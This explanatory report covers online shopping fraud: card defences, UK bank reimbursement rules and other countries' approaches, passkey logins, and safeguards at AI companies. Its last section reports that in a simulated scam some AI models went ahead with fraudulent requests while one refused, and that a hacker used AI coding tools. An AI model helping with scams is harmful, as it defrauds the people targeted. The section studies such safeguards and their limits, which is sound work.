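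Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud* reports some evidence from Visa that technical defences work. Losses from automated guessing of card details fell by 16% between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. Fraud involving tokens, which stand in for the real card number, fell by 9.6%. Visa says in Chain Store Age's *visa scams now dominate consumer payment fraud category* that "security is working, but fraud is migrating". Criminals increasingly pressure people into approving payments themselves, which tokens can't prevent.

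Some Japanese fake shops get around card protections with a refund scam. *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups from their redirectors* (2025) found several groups using it. The shop offers to refund the buyer through a payment app, but its instructions lead the buyer to send the scammer more money.

### Who should bear the loss

Banks have more reason to improve their checks if they have to refund victims. Since 7 October 2024, British payment companies have had to reimburse most people tricked by scammers into making a bank transfer within the UK. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving companies each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse claims from customers who were grossly negligent, unless those customers were vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover card payments, cryptocurrency or transfers abroad, which excludes many purchases from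 fake shops.

In the first three months, companies returned 86% of the money victims lost in cases the rule covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator.

The effect on crime is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that cases of this kind of fraud fell by 8% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, while losses rose by 12%, so the average loss rose by about 22%. Banks may have stopped many small scams, or criminals may have concentrated on richer victims. The losses also include payments that the rule doesn't cover, such as transfers abroad, and some criminals may have switched to those.

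Other governments have chosen different arrangements:

- **Australia** passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It lets the government impose duties on banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms, with fines of around A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties, but have no automatic right to a refund.
- **The European Union's** negotiators reached a provisional deal on new payment rules in November 2025. Banks would refund customers tricked by someone posing as the bank. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to compensate banks for the refunds.
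- **The United States** has a federal law from 1978 that protects people against transfers they didn't authorise. It generally gives no refund to someone whom a scammer persuaded to send the money. A 2024 bill to extend the protection expired without becoming law.

The best argument for making companies pay is that they can prevent losses that individuals can't. A bank sees thousands of payments to the same account, and a platform sees thousands of complaints about the same advertiser, while a shopper sees one website. If $5 million of better checks would prevent $20 million of losses, a bank that bears none of them has little financial reason to spend the money. Refunds also help victims who would otherwise get nothing. In the ITRC's survey, nearly nine in ten general consumer scam victims said they had asked an organisation for help and never heard back.

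Critics reply that customers may take less care if they expect a refund, and that some will make false claims. Banks may also pass the cost on to all customers or block more legitimate payments. The worry about carelessness seems overstated for large losses, since few people would risk £20,000 in the hope of a refund. It is more plausible for a £60 pair of shoes, which is one reason for the £100 deduction.

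A more serious objection to the British rule is that it leaves out the platforms. UK Finance says about 70% of these cases begin online, yet banks pay for all the refunds. Splitting the cost would give platforms a reason to check adverts more carefully, although banks and platforms would argue over where each scam began. The EU's approach avoids some of those arguments by holding a platform responsible only after it knows about the fraud, but a short-lived advert may be gone by then.

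### The login

Login defences act mainly against phishing and credential stuffing. The strongest common one is a passkey, which replaces the password with a cryptographic key stored on the customer's phone or computer. The browser uses the key only on the website that created it, so a customer who lands on a perfect copy of a bank's page at another address can't hand over the key by mistake. There is also no password for a criminal to try on other sites.

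Criminals can target whatever the passkey doesn't cover. If a shop still lets people recover an account by email, for example, a criminal can attack the email account. Device-code phishing gets around the passkey by having the victim approve the criminal's device on the genuine site.

Retailers can also make it harder to find out which email addresses have accounts by giving the same reply whether or not an address has one. They can limit repeated attempts and ask for another check before someone spends points or changes the recovery details. These measures matter most for customers who still reuse passwords. They don't protect a shopper who chooses to pay a fake shop.

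### Safeguards at AI companies

According to their threat reports, AI companies train their models to refuse fraudulent requests, and they close accounts that they link to crime. In Squire's simulated furniture scam, Grok 4.7 refused in every conversation, so refusals can work even when the scam looks like an ordinary sale. But other models went ahead with the scam, and a scammer could use one of those instead.

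An account ban has more effect on someone who depends on a particular model. The hacker Fagerland observed used both Claude Code and DeepSeek, and would have had to use DeepSeek for more of the work if Anthropic had closed the account.

No company can ban someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. That model may be weaker than the best commercial ones, but it costs so little per conversation that a simple scam can still make money with a lower success rate. Safeguards on the best commercial models are therefore more likely to hinder difficult crimes, such as breaking into a company, than the writing of scam messages.

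Restricting open models would also take tools away from defenders. Kaur and colleagues built ReDence from two small models, one of them the open-weight Qwen3.5. It needs only 3.4 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a small registrar could run it on an ordinary gaming computer to check incoming complaints.
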